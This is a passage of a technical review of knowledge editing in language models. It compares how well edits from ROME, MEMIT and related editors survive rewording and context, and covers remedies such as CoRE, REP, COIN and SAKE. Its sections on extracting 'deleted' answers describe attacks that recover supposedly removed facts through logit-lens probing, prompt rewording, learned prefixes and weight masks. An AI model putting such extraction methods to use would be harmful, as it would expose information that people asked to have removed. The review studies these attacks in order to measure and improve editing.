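Yan and colleagues then tested the edits themselves, one at a time, on 400 other facts. An edit succeeded if the new answer was the model's most probable one. These are the results for CounterFact:

| Model | Editor | Edit prompt (%) | Reworded subject (%) | Shuffled subject (%) | After 512 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 100.0 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
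| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 73.3 | 30.0 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 99.9 | 71.1 | 14.6 | 94.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 99.7 | 84.0 | 29.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | ROME | 99.6 | 63.2 | 20.0 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 99.6 | 75.9 | 31.4 | 97.6 |

Success was lower on zsRE. ROME's success rate there on Llama-2-7B was 92.1% on the edit prompt, 44.4% with reworded subjects, 4.7% with shuffled subjects and 68.2% after the long context.

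The shuffled subjects are useful for studying keys, but users wouldn't ask about them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that "ia Sloven" isn't a name for Slovenia, so a model that doesn't place it in Antarctica has made no mistake. The reworded subjects are more realistic, although some of the names GPT-4o mini produced may be loose descriptions that the unedited model wouldn't have recognised either. Any answer other than the edited one counts as a failure, so a failure doesn't always mean that the model reverted to its original answer.

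### How well key similarity explains the failures

An error in ROME's original code led to the most direct test. The formula should use the averaged key throughout, but the code used the key without any prefix in one place in the denominator. This rarely mattered, but for a few subjects the two keys differed so much that the denominator was close to zero and the update became enormous. One such edit to GPT-2 XL raised its perplexity from 69 to about 26,000, meaning the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

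Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, corrected the formula and tried these subjects again. The models stayed intact, but most of the edits now failed, even on the edit prompt. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all the subjects were single tokens at the very start of the prompt. Keys at that position are unusual because the model has no earlier text to draw on, so they were far from the averaged key. Yang and colleagues then put one of the editor's own random prefixes before the test prompt:

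| Model | Success without prefix (%) | Success with prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J | 30.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.7 | 91.3 |

The two columns differ only in the text before the subject, and changing that text brought the key back near the one used for the edit. This is strong evidence that a mismatch between keys can make an edit fail. However, the evidence comes from rare cases, and the prefix helped much less on paraphrases, where success stayed between 17% and 33%.

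*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) also corrected the code and compared two choices of key in GPT-J. Using the key from the edit prompt alone, instead of averaging over prefixes, raised efficacy from 97.9% to 99.9% but lowered paraphrase success from 96.2% to 94.1%. The formula predicts both changes, since the edit prompt then gets r = 1 exactly while other prompts tend to get less. Locality also fell, from 59.5% to 52.6%, which the formula doesn't obviously predict.

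*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that the keys for original and rephrased prompts become less similar in later layers. ROME's success on rephrased prompts also falls as it edits later layers, while its success on the edit prompt stays high. The mismatch between keys may not be the whole cause, because editing a later layer also leaves fewer layers in which attention can copy the new value to the end of the prompt.

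The results from Yan and colleagues broadly follow the order the theory predicts, with long context changing the key least and doing the least damage. But 89.8% is a high success rate for prompts whose similarity can fall as low as 0.2. The 61.0% rate for reworded subjects is also surprisingly high. Most of them fall below 0.4, the break-even point in the Tim Cook example, so by that threshold most of these edits should have failed.

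One possible reason is that ROME makes a much larger change than it needs to. If the full edit adds 10 logits to overcome a lead of 2, any prompt with r above 0.2 will succeed, which would fit all three results reasonably well. Another possibility is that the later layers do not pass the change on in proportion. Yan and colleagues derive their conditions by assuming that the edited value reaches the output directly, through a single attention layer. They argue that this is the most important route but acknowledge that the real signal passes through further layers. In Llama-2-7B, more than 20 layers follow the one they edited. Those layers could amplify a small shift toward the new answer or restore the old one, as in Park and colleagues' example, where "Apple" gradually returned after a question about the iPhone.

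Text related to the old answer also seems to cause failures that changes to the key don't fully explain. Park and colleagues found that MEMIT edits failed more often after a sentence containing a word linked to the old answer than after a random sentence. Both kinds of sentence change the key, and nobody has measured whether the related ones change it more. They may instead increase the old answer's lead, in which case the edit could fail even if r doesn't fall.

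Paraphrases could distinguish between these explanations. On Llama-2-7B, ROME succeeded on 63.8% of paraphrased prompts, hardly more than with reworded subjects. If a paraphrase changes only the words after the subject's name, r stays the same, so any failure must arise in the later layers. If it adds a sentence before the name, the key changes too. Yan and colleagues do not report the two kinds separately or compare similarity and success prompt by prompt. They show that edits survive rewording more often when an added module, Robust Edit Pathway, moves a subject's keys closer together. Recording r for every test prompt would show how many of the remaining failures occur even when most of the edit gets through.

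## Is the old fact erased, or still stored inside the edited model?

The old answer can usually be recovered after an edit. Researchers have restored the original model's answer for most edits made with ROME and MEMIT, either by changing the edited weights again or by putting a specially trained prefix before the question. It is less clear how often the recovered answer comes from a stored fact, because a model can sometimes guess the old answer from the question alone.

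### Extracting "deleted" answers

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, treated this as a security problem. Someone who asks a company to delete their phone number from a model would not be satisfied if an attacker could still narrow it down to 20 candidates. Patil and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in a short list of candidates.

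Researchers used ROME to replace the answers to 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew with the word "dummy", then tried to recover the original answers in two ways. The first method applied the logit lens to the middle layers and listed the most probable words, or the words whose probability changed most from one layer to the next. The second reworded the question automatically and sampled several replies, which required no access to the model's internals.

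The old answer was among 20 candidates taken from the model's middle layers for 38% of the facts, and among 20 candidates obtained by rewording the prompt for 29%. When only one candidate was taken from the middle layers, it was the old answer for 18% of the facts. After MEMIT edits on zsRE facts, the old answer could be recovered from the middle layers for 89% of them.

Patil and colleagues also tested ordinary edits, which install a false answer instead of "dummy". After editing with ROME, they could recover the old answer from the middle layers for over 99% of the CounterFact facts, but for at most 45% of the zsRE facts. Rewording the prompt recovered it for 20% of the CounterFact facts and 10% of the zsRE facts.

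The best defence tested against these attacks extended the edit so that no word stood out in the middle layers. On CounterFact with ROME, this cut the success rate of both middle-layer attacks to about 2%, but the rewording attack still worked 28% of the time.

Twenty guesses is generous for some of these questions. Many CounterFact prompts ask for a language, a country or a sport, and a list of 20 common languages would include most people's mother tongue even if the model had no information about those people. The main results have no baseline for this kind of guessing, so they show that the edits did not reliably stop the old answers from being extracted, but not how many of those answers came from memory of the particular fact.

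### Prefixes about the old answer

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one after certain prefixes. Suppose an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The three prefixes would be:

- a Wikipedia summary about Biden, of up to three sentences
- the name "Joe Biden", repeated several times
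- the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

CHED's linked-word sentences merely distract the model, but these prefixes put the old answer directly in front of it. The table shows how often the old answer came back in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact facts:

| Editor | Wikipedia summary (%) | Repeated name (%) | Question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
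| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These rates describe facts that are unusually easy to bring back, not edits in general. To build the test set, the researchers edited facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, tried the prefixes, and kept only the cases in which the old answer came back under at least one of those editors. They did not use AlphaEdit or PMET to select the facts, which makes the high rates for those two editors more striking, but those rates still come from the same easily recovered facts.

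The model may also be copying the name from the prompt, as an unedited Llama-3 often did when a sentence in Park and colleagues' tests named the new answer. Even if the edit had completely erased who was president, the model might say "Joe Biden" after reading the name several times. Repeating a third person's name would show how much of the effect is copying, but the paper's three prefixes all concern the old answer.

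### How the old answer gets back in

To trace the reversions, the researchers ran the same edited model with and without a prefix, then copied one internal vector at a time from the run with the prefix into the run without it. Vectors from the end of the prompt in the later layers put the old answer ahead of the new one, while vectors from the subject's last token in the early layers only made the new answer less probable.

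The logit lens results were similar. With a prefix, the new answer was weaker at the subject's name in roughly layers 5 to 15, but it still ranked above the old answer there. A mismatch between keys would produce this pattern, since text before the name changes the key and reduces the edit's effect.

The old answer seems to enter later, through attention. The researchers switched off the attention heads whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the old answer a probability above 10%. For ROME on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while the new answer's rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer was still more likely on average, so other parts of the model must also have contributed to it. The effect was largest for MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the old answer's probability fell from 57.5% to 32.4% and the new answer's rose from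 12.2% to 26.1%.

The paper concludes that these heads encode the original knowledge. As further evidence, the researchers split each head's output matrix into components and found that a few components were often enough to produce the old answer. But a head's output also depends on its input, and here the prefix already contained the old answer. A head that copies names from earlier text would behave the same way without storing anything about presidents. The experiment shows that the heads help bring back the old answer, but not that they store it.

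### One mask for many edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* tests for the old answer without adding text to the prompt, using a mask that sets selected entries of an edited weight matrix to zero. The researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits to make the old answer more probable than the new one, while changing few weights and keeping the model's output close to the original model's. They applied the same mask to 1,700 edits of other facts. For MEMIT, they trained a mask on a batch of 1,000 edits and tested it on another 1,000, masking only one of the edited layers.

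These are the results on the unseen edits:

| Editor | Model | Weights set to zero (%) | Old answer beats new (%) | Top prediction matches original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

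Without the mask, the old answer beat the new one in at most 7% of cases. An 82% success rate may be close to the best possible for GPT-2 XL, since in Meng and colleagues' tests the unedited model gave the true answer the higher probability on only 78% of CounterFact's prompts about similar subjects.

The researchers attribute the results to what they call overattention. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edits normally contributes little to the answer. After an edit, it contributes about 35 times as much to the new answer as it normally does to the old one. Attention in the later layers carries this signal to the end of the prompt, where it outweighs the old answer. The mask removes the surge in attention but leaves the later MLPs' contributions largely unchanged. On this account, the edit suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

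ROME puts the new answer at the subject's name and relies on attention to carry it from there, so a surge in attention is unsurprising in itself. Wang and colleagues' experiment on attention drift provides more direct support, because restoring the original attention weights made the new answer much less probable. The evidence that the later MLPs still process the old fact is weaker. These layers contribute similarly for edited and original facts, but how much a layer supports an answer doesn't show which fact it stores.

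Only 18% of the weights that the trained mask removed from GPT-2 XL were among those ROME had changed most, so the mask does more than delete the largest changes. Zeroing the most heavily changed weights also reversed over 90% of edits, but required removing about 30% of the matrix. The mask seems to remove a smaller set of weights through which many different edits take effect.

To test whether edits need those weights, the researchers left the mask in place while ROME computed new edits. Success fell from 98% to 38%. ROME clearly depends on something the mask disrupts, though testing a random mask of the same size would help show how specific the effect is. The masked weights are not necessary for every edit, since 38% still succeeded.

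### Undoing edits without training

The mask was trained on thousands of old answers, so it might have learned which answers are typical for each kind of question. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this possibility in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* with a method that doesn't need training, old answers or a copy of the original weights.

Singular value decomposition splits any weight matrix into a sum of simple components, ordered by size. A ROME edit adds one such component, often a large one. In GPT-2 XL, the rows of the edited matrix's largest component pointed in almost the same direction as those of the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). Youssef and colleagues therefore deleted the largest few components and kept the rest.

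They tested this on 310 single ROME edits and deleted up to 15 components. The table shows the best result for each model:

| Model | Original next word returns (%) | New answer remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Choosing the best number of components to delete requires knowing the original answers, but nearby numbers gave similar results. Deleting the components removed the edit more often than it restored the original output, perhaps because they also held parts of the original matrix.

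These scores measure how well the method undid the edit, which is not quite the same as recovering the old fact. For example, one edit made London the place where the music producer Bruce Fairbairn died. Both the original model and the model after the reversal continued the prompt "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "the age of 8". The test counts this as a success, although it doesn't name a place. The tests of the mask have the same problem when they use the original model's top prediction for comparison.

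Edits that change several layers were generally harder to undo. For single MEMIT edits, the original next word returned in at most 55% of cases on Qwen2.5-7B and 75% on Mistral-7B. AlphaEdit's changes hardly stood out among the largest components, and the best result on Llama-3-8B, 64%, required deleting 2,162 of the 4,096 components in each edited matrix. This suggests that much of the information behind the original outputs lies outside the edited matrices, since so many of them returned after such a large deletion.

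*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* reports a similar pattern in an attempt to undo 50 of 100 CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8B. The original next word returned for 76% of the selected ROME edits, 59% of the MEMIT edits and 50% of the AlphaEdit edits. Of the edits that should have stayed, 84%, 55% and 57% respectively kept the edited next word. Recovery may be lower with MEMIT and AlphaEdit because their changes are harder to separate from everything else in the weights, rather than because they erase more.

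The same paper reports a test that doesn't change the weights. On the edit prompts, Llama-3-8B edited with ROME never began its answer with the same word as the original model. When the researchers supplied the original model's first word, 54% of the words after it matched the original answer. An edit may therefore change little beyond the start of an answer. But some of these matches would be easy to produce without the fact, just as "Coppola" is easy to guess after "Horacio".

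### A prefix that works on many facts

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, also left the edited weights unchanged. Their method, MEMENTO, learns one prefix from 1,000 edited facts and applies it to 1,000 others. The prefix is the same for every question, so, unlike the Joe Biden prefixes, it can't supply the old answer for each fact.

The prefix consists of vectors that don't correspond to ordinary words. Across three models and five editors, it restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of the held-out facts. A plain-text version, which anyone who had it could type into a chatbot, restored 49%. The vector prefixes also worked on models edited with a different method from the one used in training, with average success rates of 74% to 83%.

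The prefix appears to work partly by weakening the edit. In models edited with MEMIT, it changed the subject's key so much that the edit's contribution at the edited layers shrank by 64% to 87%. The old answer then gained probability in the later layers, much as it does in an unedited model. But the edit's contribution shrank by a similar amount for facts that did not come back, so weakening the edit was not enough by itself to bring back the old answer.

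On average, MEMENTO's prefixes also raised the share of correct answers from unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1%, as judged by another language model. This suggests that models can hold facts that an ordinary prompt fails to bring out. If so, a model's failure to give an answer is poor evidence that it has lost the fact, whether or not anyone has edited that fact.

But the prefix may also train the model to give a certain kind of answer. A model might complete "Niboshi was created in" with a date, when the answer in CounterFact is "Japan". Training on CounterFact would encourage it to name a country. Consistent with this, the share of replies that began with the exact expected answer rose even more, from 21.1% to 50.9%. Some of the "recovered" answers in edited models could come from the same improvement.

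Two of the results are also hard to reconcile. On the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the prefix learned from MEMIT edits raised the share of replies beginning with the expected answer from 29% to 72%, so it changed how at least 43% of the replies began. Yet when the edited model received that prefix, its top prediction matched the original model's 84% of the time. One possible explanation is that the two tests used different questions. Another is that the two models respond differently to the prefix, although their internal vectors were almost identical when both received it.

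When Baser and colleagues applied versions of the mask from *One Mask to Rule Them All* to unedited models, factual recall mostly fell, in one case from 21.7% to 4.4%. A general improvement in recall therefore can't explain why the mask reverses edits.

### Suppression or erasure?

Success on held-out facts shows that the mask or prefix did not just memorise the old answers. The answers to new questions must come from the edited model, the questions themselves, or general patterns learned in training.

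Some prompts contain or hint at the answer. One MEMENTO prompt is "Boeing KC-46 is a product of", and the expected answer is "Boeing". A French-sounding name makes French a good guess for someone's mother tongue. General patterns could also make the old answers easier to guess, because the 1,000 MEMIT edits used to test the mask had only 172 different old answers, spread over ten relations that also appeared in training.

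Guessing is unlikely to explain all of these results. Without further training, the ROME mask also reversed edits on ten new relations, with success rates of 77% on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama-3.2-3B. Youssef and colleagues recovered original outputs with no training at all. A cleaner test would be to teach a model invented facts about invented people, edit those facts, and then try to recover the original answers. If the names contained no clues to the answers, recovering them more often than chance would mean they came from what the model had learned. None of these studies includes such a test.

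The way ROME works also makes complete erasure unlikely. It changes only one weight matrix and fully cancels the old value only for the edit's own key, so the old fact can remain elsewhere in the model.

The explanations mostly describe different stages of the same process. The edit adds a strong component to a matrix, the subject's key activates it, and attention carries the resulting signal to the end of the prompt. Deleting the component, changing the key or blocking the signal can each bring back the old answer. The two apparently conflicting accounts of late attention are also compatible, because attention may carry the new answer when the model reads only the edited subject's name, and the old answer when a prefix supplies it.

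AlphaEdit fits this pattern least well, because its edits can be hard to find in the weights even when a prompt can still recover the old answer. Youssef and colleagues trained models to read the new answer from edited weights, which worked for 96% of ROME edits on Llama-3-8B but only 3% of AlphaEdit edits. Yet MEMENTO restored the original top prediction for 80% to 85% of facts edited with AlphaEdit.

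## Which editing and training techniques make edits sturdier?

Several techniques make edits sturdier, mostly against the specific problem each was designed for. On Llama-3-8B, an editor called CoRE raised the success rate after a distracting sentence from 72.7% to 83.1%. Other techniques help with reworded subjects, facts learned from a passage, and users who express doubt. The gains are smaller or unmeasured when the prompts, the number of edits or the model differ from those in the original tests.

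### Computing the edit from harder prompts

The most direct way to make edits sturdier is to compute each one from more varied text. Ye and colleagues object that this takes extra data and computing, when speed is a main reason to edit a model.

MEMIT's short prefixes add some variety, but each starts with an ordinary word such as "The" or "Because" and rarely relates to Tim Cook or Apple, so MEMIT rarely has to make the edit work in a context that favours the old answer.

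CoRE, which Park and colleagues built on MEMIT, replaces these prefixes with 15 sentences for each fact. Five contain the subject, five the old answer and five the new one. These sentences change the subject's value vector much more than MEMIT's prefixes do. Adding sentences, up to 18, barely increased the variation, so their content matters more than their number.

CoRE also adds a penalty to the search for the new value. After ordinary MEMIT edits, the vectors at the subject's last token differed more from one prefix to another than they had before editing, especially in later layers. The penalty discourages such differences:

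penalty = (λ / LD) × Σℓ Σi<j ‖hᵢ(ℓ) − hⱼ(ℓ)‖²

- hᵢ(ℓ) is the model's internal vector in layer ℓ when it reads prefix i, and hⱼ(ℓ) is the one for prefix j.
- The sums run over every pair of prefixes in each of L layers. With 15 prefixes, that makes 105 pairs per layer.
- D is the length of each vector, so dividing by LD keeps the penalty from growing with the size of the model.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty. Higher values tended to lower success on the plain edit prompt but did less harm to the model's general abilities.

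On Llama-3-8B, the penalty covers the 28 layers after the edited one. These are the results after 1,000 edits:

| Test | MEMIT (%) | With CoRE's sentences (%) | With sentences and penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence before the prompt | 90.9 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| Word linked to the old answer | 72.7 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| Old answer itself | 46.4 | 49.8 | 55.4 |
| Paraphrases | 73.2 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
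| Locality | 34.7 | 35.3 | 34.8 |

The sentences account for most of the gain after a linked word, while the penalty accounts for most of the gain when the old answer appears. On Mistral-7B, however, the penalty also contributed more in the linked-word test, adding 5.6 points compared with 3.2 from the sentences. Park and colleagues did not test the penalty with MEMIT's original prefixes, so it may only work well alongside the harder sentences.

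The linked-word test is more convincing. For each fact, CHED, the benchmark behind these tests, has 15 sentences that name the subject or one of the answers, and CoRE uses 15 sentences of the same kind to compute the edit. Park and colleagues don't say whether the two sets differ. If they overlap, the 55.4% is too high.

CoRE makes edits stronger in general and also less prone to distraction. When the sentence came from a user, CoRE succeeded 84.9% of the time after a sentence with a linked word and 92.2% after a random one. This gap was 7.3 points, compared with 13.5 for MEMIT. Park and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the edited model paying less attention to words linked to the old answer. But in plain text, those words drew the most attention in 58% of cases with CoRE and 59% with MEMIT, a difference that is probably too small to explain much.

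A different base editor may help at least as much. Park and colleagues tested SUIT, an editor that computes keys and values within selected subspaces, against other editors and averaged each one's success over CHED's six kinds of sentence. MEMIT scored 74.5%, AlphaEdit 91.0% and SUIT 93.7%. The comparison leaves out CoRE, and MEMIT's scores differ too much between the SUIT and CoRE papers to compare CoRE's results with these.

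Varied text also helps in a different kind of model. Diffusion language models fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so an editor can vary what comes after the prompt as well as what comes before it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the options:

| Text used to compute the edit | LLaDA-8B: paraphrases (%) | LLaDA-8B: locality (%) | Dream-7B: paraphrases (%) | Dream-7B: locality (%) |
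|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt only | 38.2 | 76.1 | 68.2 | 76.4 |
| With varied prefixes | 49.4 | 75.1 | 85.4 | 74.6 |
| With varied prefixes and suffixes | 67.9 | 73.7 | 99.2 | 73.0 |

An ordinary language model predicts its answer before reading any text that follows, so only the gains from prefixes (11 and 17 points) have an equivalent in such a model.

More prompts can also make an edit worse. *SAKE* describes an experiment that gave MEMIT the edit prompt plus ten prompts about consequences of each new fact. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT with these extra prompts correctly answered only 10% of questions that used another name for the subject, compared with 52% for ROME. One likely reason is that prompts about the same subject share nearly the same key, but the editor computes a separate value for each, so the matrix has to map one key to several different values.

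### Bringing a subject's keys together

Robust Edit Pathway (REP) leaves the edit prompts alone and changes the keys. Yan and colleagues had found that "Republic of Slovenia" often produces a key so far from the one for "Slovenia" that little of the edit gets through. REP adds a small network, called an adapter, just before the edited matrix. It moves the keys for a subject's other names toward the key that the editor used:

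new key = k + g(k) × p(k)

Here k is the model's own key, p(k) is a proposed shift, and g(k) is a gate that sets how much of the shift to apply. The adapter computes the gate separately for each token. When the gate is below 0.9, REP leaves the key unchanged.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = −|(k̂ / ‖k̂‖)ᵀC⁻¹k*| + α × MSE(k̂*, k*)

In the first part, k̂ is the shifted key for another name, and k* is the key used for the edit. The term inside the bars is their whitened similarity, so the loss falls as the keys come closer. Dividing by the key's length prevents the adapter from raising the similarity just by making the key longer. In the second part, k̂* is the adapter's output for k*, and the mean squared error (MSE) penalizes changes to that key. α sets the balance between the two parts.

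Because the loss takes the absolute value of the similarity, a strongly negative similarity counts as much as a strongly positive one, even though it would push the model away from the new answer. The results suggest that this rarely happens. A more serious gap is that neither part of the loss includes keys for other subjects, so nothing in it directly trains the gate to stay closed for Slovakia.

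Yan and colleagues had ten names for each subject. They trained the adapter on five and tested it on all ten. The arrows show success without and with REP:

| Model | Editor | Names seen in training (%) | Unseen names (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 61.0 → 88.0 | 62.6 → 75.5 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 73.3 → 89.9 | 73.4 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 71.1 → 95.5 | 71.8 → 84.8 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
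| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 84.0 → 93.1 | 82.4 → 89.2 | 89.2 → 85.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | ROME | 63.2 → 81.0 | 62.7 → 75.6 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 75.9 → 95.7 | 74.8 → 89.7 | 90.3 → 81.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | EMMET | 71.5 → 92.9 | 70.5 → 89.2 | 92.5 → 76.4 |

The column for unseen names is the better guide to practice, because nobody can list every name a user might choose. For ROME on Llama-2-7B, the adapter adds 13 points on unseen names, about half its gain on names from training. It does this without access to the new answer.

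The loss of locality depends heavily on the model. The paper's main text reports losses of no more than about 1.6 points, which is true of Llama-2-7B, but on Qwen2-7B they range from about 4 to 16 points. A higher threshold protects locality better, but beyond some point it also reduces the gain on reworded subjects.

REP helped much less with ordinary paraphrases, raising ROME's success on Llama-2-7B from 63.8% to 66.9%. Many paraphrases change only the words after the subject's name, and those words cannot affect the key. After 512 tokens of unrelated text, success was already about 90% without REP, which added less than 2 points.

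All these tests used one edit at a time. Yan and colleagues chose this setting because even a single robust edit proved difficult. With 1,000 edits, a model would need adapters that detect 1,000 subjects without opening the wrong gate, and the locality losses on Qwen2-7B suggest this could be hard.

### Learning facts from a whole passage

New facts often come in an article rather than a single sentence. The natural way to teach them is to fine-tune the model on the article, training it to predict each word from all the words before it. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* shows that the model's recall of each fact then tends to depend on the text that came before it in the article.

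In one example, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a short passage about the French actress Blanchette Brunoy, which said that she began acting in the 1930s. When later prompted with "Brunoy began her acting career in", the model continued with "the 1990s". The model recalled facts near the end of a passage least accurately. Across 975 passages, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones was as much as 56% lower for later facts than for the first.

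The model might have failed to learn the later facts. To test this, the researchers put the text that had originally preceded each fact before the question about it, after checking that this text did not contain the answer. The probability of the right answer recovered almost completely. This is good evidence that the model had stored the facts but needed the earlier text to retrieve them. Some of the recovery could come from guessing, since a passage about an actress born in 1915 narrows down when she started acting. Giving the same text to an unedited model would show how much of the recovery guessing explains.

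The paper also proves that one training step can cause this problem in a very simple transformer. Suppose the model attends equally to a relevant word, such as "Brunoy", and an incidental word from earlier in the passage. With a learning rate of 0.8, the paper's formulas give these raw scores after the step:

| Words present | New answer | Old answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and incidental | 0.80 | 0.50 | New |
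| Relevant only | 0.57 | 0.71 | Old |

Training attaches the new answer to "Brunoy" and the incidental word together. Without the incidental word, the new answer loses part of its support, and the older association with "Brunoy" is stronger. In this simple model, a learning rate above 1 would make the new answer stronger with or without the incidental word. Real models seem harder to fix, because increasing the number of training steps from 10 to 30 did not reduce the problem.

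Two obvious remedies also failed. Training on each sentence separately helped a little with later facts but harmed earlier ones, perhaps because the model could no longer tell whom "she" referred to. Training on several paraphrases of the passage lowered scores throughout. These results do not rule out synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses many different documents and so varies the text far more.

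The researchers' own method, COIN, trains the model to make the same prediction with and without the distant text. It adds this term to the usual loss:

alignment loss = average over positions t of KL(P(next word | all words up to t) ‖ P(next word | last k words up to t))

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The window k is 5 tokens for chat models and 10 for models without chat training. Another term limits changes to the layer's output on ordinary Wikipedia text, using the same kind of key statistics as ROME's matrix C.

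With ordinary fine-tuning, the overlap score fell by 41.8% from the first fact in a passage to the last ones, compared with 22.9% with COIN. COIN also raised average scores. On Llama-3-8B, the overlap score rose from 51.8 to 60.2 when the model completed sentences and from 42.8 to 47.0 when it answered questions. The alignment loss accounted for most of the gain on sentence completion, where the score reached 58.6 without the other term. On a second set of passages, the two terms helped about equally.

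The five-token window will often leave out the subject's name, which could teach the model to give the same answer about other people. In "Brunoy began her acting career in", the last five words could apply to any actress, yet the loss rewards the model for predicting "the 1930s" from them. The scores above do not measure this kind of overfitting. The paper also reports that COIN preserved performance on GLUE, a general language benchmark, after editing 256 passages at once, but GLUE would not detect the problem either.

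COIN's results on multi-step questions also look better than they are. It scored 75.9% on MQuAKE, compared with 40.2% for AlphaEdit, but an answer counted as right if it was more probable than the old one. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 71.7% by that measure, yet the fine-tuned model wrote the right answer only 5.6% of the time.

Larger models need a remedy more. In tests of Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the drop for later facts was steeper in the larger ones. The researchers tested COIN itself only on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and its extra predictions slow training.

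### Steering the model as it answers

*SAKE* leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal vectors, or activations, while it processes a question. It prepares each edit as follows:

1. A language model writes 100 paraphrases of the edit prompt.
2. The unedited model reads each paraphrase, and SAKE records the final-layer vector at the last token, just before the old answer would appear.
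3. The model reads the paraphrases again, this time after an instruction to repeat the sentence with the new answer. SAKE records those vectors too.
4. SAKE computes a linear map, m(h) = Ah + b, that gives the first set of vectors the same average and the same spread as the second.

SAKE measures how far each question lies from the centre of the paraphrases. If the distance is below a threshold, SAKE applies the map to the last vector before the model produces its answer. Raising the threshold makes the edit apply to more paraphrases but also to more unrelated questions.

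Matching the spread as well as the average made edits more likely to hold up under paraphrasing. On Llama-2-7B, SAKE succeeded on 82% of paraphrases, compared with 41% for adding only the difference between the two averages and 68% for ROME. However, SAKE's locality was 86%, lower than ROME's 93%.

SAKE's most striking results come from Ma and colleagues' two doubt prompts, of which only the second names the old answer. The table shows how often 150 edited facts survived. ActAdd is an older steering method that adds the difference between the vectors for two contrasting prompts:

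| Method | GPT-2 XL: first prompt (%) | GPT-2 XL: second prompt (%) | Llama-2-7B: first prompt (%) | Llama-2-7B: second prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| ROME | 33.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 23.3 |
| ActAdd | 82.0 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 98.0 |
| SAKE | 98.7 | 98.7 | 92.0 | 98.7 |

The timing of the change probably explains most of this. ROME acts at the subject's name, so the rest of the prompt can still weaken its effect in later layers. SAKE acts after the model has processed the whole prompt, so the user's doubt is unlikely to undo it. ActAdd, which uses simpler arithmetic, also did well, so the linear map seems to matter less here than for paraphrases.

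In the second prompt, as printed in the appendix, the user always objects with a sentence about the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary, whatever the edited fact is. This may be a mistake in the appendix, but if the researchers used that wording, the prompt hardly challenged most of the edits.

SAKE also replaces only the vector at the end of the prompt, and the model then generates its reply without further edits. That is enough to start an answer with "Amazon", but nothing in the method stops the next sentence from returning to Apple. The paper reports no test of longer replies.

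### Which gains carry over?

The four techniques have passed quite different tests:

| Technique | Test text not used for the edit | Edits in the model | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRE | Sentences with linked words | 1,000 | 8 billion parameters |
| REP | Other names for the same subject | 1 | 7 billion |
| COIN | Questions without the earlier text | Up to 256 passages | 8 billion |
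| SAKE | Two doubt prompts | A separate map for each edit | 7 billion |

CoRE is the best-supported choice for making many edits, but its advantage varies. On GPT-J, it succeeded 76.7% of the time after a linked word, compared with 76.6% for PMET, which has no special protection against context. On zsRE questions with no distracting text, CoRE scored about 1 point higher than MEMIT on Llama-3-8B but 2 points lower on GPT-J.

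SAKE's separate maps avoid the interference that builds up when many edits share the same weights, and they make edits easy to remove. But each new map adds another region that an unrelated question might fall into, and the paper does not report how accuracy changes as the number of stored edits grows. It compares thresholds on the first 150 CounterFact edits, which it also uses for the doubt prompts, so the chosen threshold may suit those edits unusually well.

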